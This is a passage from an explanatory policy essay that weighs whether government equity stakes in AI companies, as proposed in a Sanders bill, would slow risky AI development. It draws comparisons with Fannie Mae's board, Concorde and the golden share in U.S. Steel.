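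The earlier record isn't encouraging either. Fannie Mae's regulator found that the company had misstated its earnings by about $10.6 billion between 1998 and 2004. Presidential appointees were on the board for all but the last few months of that period. Presidents also gave some of these seats to political allies, as when Bill Clinton appointed his former adviser Rahm Emanuel to Freddie Mac's board in 2000. The appointees had only five of 18 votes, so they could not have overruled the other directors, whereas Sanders's fund would have half the stock.

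Fannie Mae faced competitive pressure much like that on a cautious lab. The inquiry's majority concluded that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac "followed rather than led Wall Street", although one dissenting member, Peter Wallison, blamed government housing policy for much of the crisis. If the majority is right, public directors at only those two companies could have kept them out of the worst lending but could not have stopped it elsewhere. Sanders's plan would differ by covering every large competitor.

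Fannie Mae would have benefited within about two years if its board had waited and kept to better loans, but an AI lab that waits may not benefit. When investors stopped buying the private banks' mortgage securities in 2007, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac quickly regained their market share. Better loans would also have reduced the losses that led the government to take control of Fannie Mae in September 2008. A lab that waited might also gain customers after a rival's accident, but not if the accident was a catastrophe that affected everyone.

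### What would a government owner want?

President Trump told reporters in June that making the public partners in AI companies "would make 'em rich", according to Axios. He has also boasted that the government's Intel stake, which cost $8.9 billion, was worth over $60 billion, Engadget reported. An owner who sees a public stake as a source of wealth would not be eager to delay a profitable model.

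Sanders's bill would create a similar temptation. His office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. If the commission voted for a slowdown that cut the companies' value by a fifth, each person's payment would fall by about $200. The commissioners would be unelected, but elected politicians would nominate and confirm them. Under the bill, the payments must not require the fund to sell its stock, so much of the money would have to come from company dividends. The commission would therefore have a reason to want large dividends.

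In *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Leddy reports a broader objection from Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The government buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them, so he thinks it cannot stay neutral if it also owns part of them. Axios made the same point about Altman's idea, writing that the officials deciding whether to hold back an OpenAI model would have a financial interest in the outcome. Equal stakes in every lab would remove officials' reason to favor OpenAI over Anthropic, but they would still have a reason to let both release their models.

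Governments can also value national advantage more than money. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build the supersonic airliner Concorde together. Two years later a new British government wanted to cancel it, but the treaty had no exit clause, and both countries went on paying for an aircraft that only their own national airlines ever bought. Concorde shows that a state can keep a project going long after private investors would have given up, so people who might welcome state ownership as a way to slow AI companies can't be sure it would have that effect.

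In AI, the rival would be China. One of Sanders's seven commissioners would represent public safety or national security interests, and the others would hear the same warnings about falling behind. If the fund had held half of Anthropic in February 2026, its directors might have pressed the company to accept the Pentagon's terms on autonomous weapons. They might instead have defended the company's refusal, since the commission would be independent of the Pentagon. Either way, the founders could no longer have been sure of deciding the matter themselves.

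Foreign labs would have no American public directors, but as with the accord, this matters mainly for long delays. The bill would also miss some American labs, because it covers only companies with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts. After leaving OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever raised billions of dollars for a new lab, Safe Superintelligence, that had no product to sell. A lab like that could hire researchers who disliked a slowdown elsewhere. Moving to Microsoft, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023, would not help those researchers avoid public control, because the public would own half of Microsoft's AI business too.

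Congress could avoid the conflict over returns by giving the public votes without stock. The government got a similar arrangement in June 2025, when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel. It received a "golden share", which pays nothing but lets the president appoint one director and veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad. A golden share in each lab could carry a veto over training or releasing a dangerous model, and no one's dividend would depend on how the government used it. The government would still have an incentive to pursue national advantage, though. Within months of the purchase, the administration used its influence to stop U.S. Steel from winding down work at a plant in Illinois.
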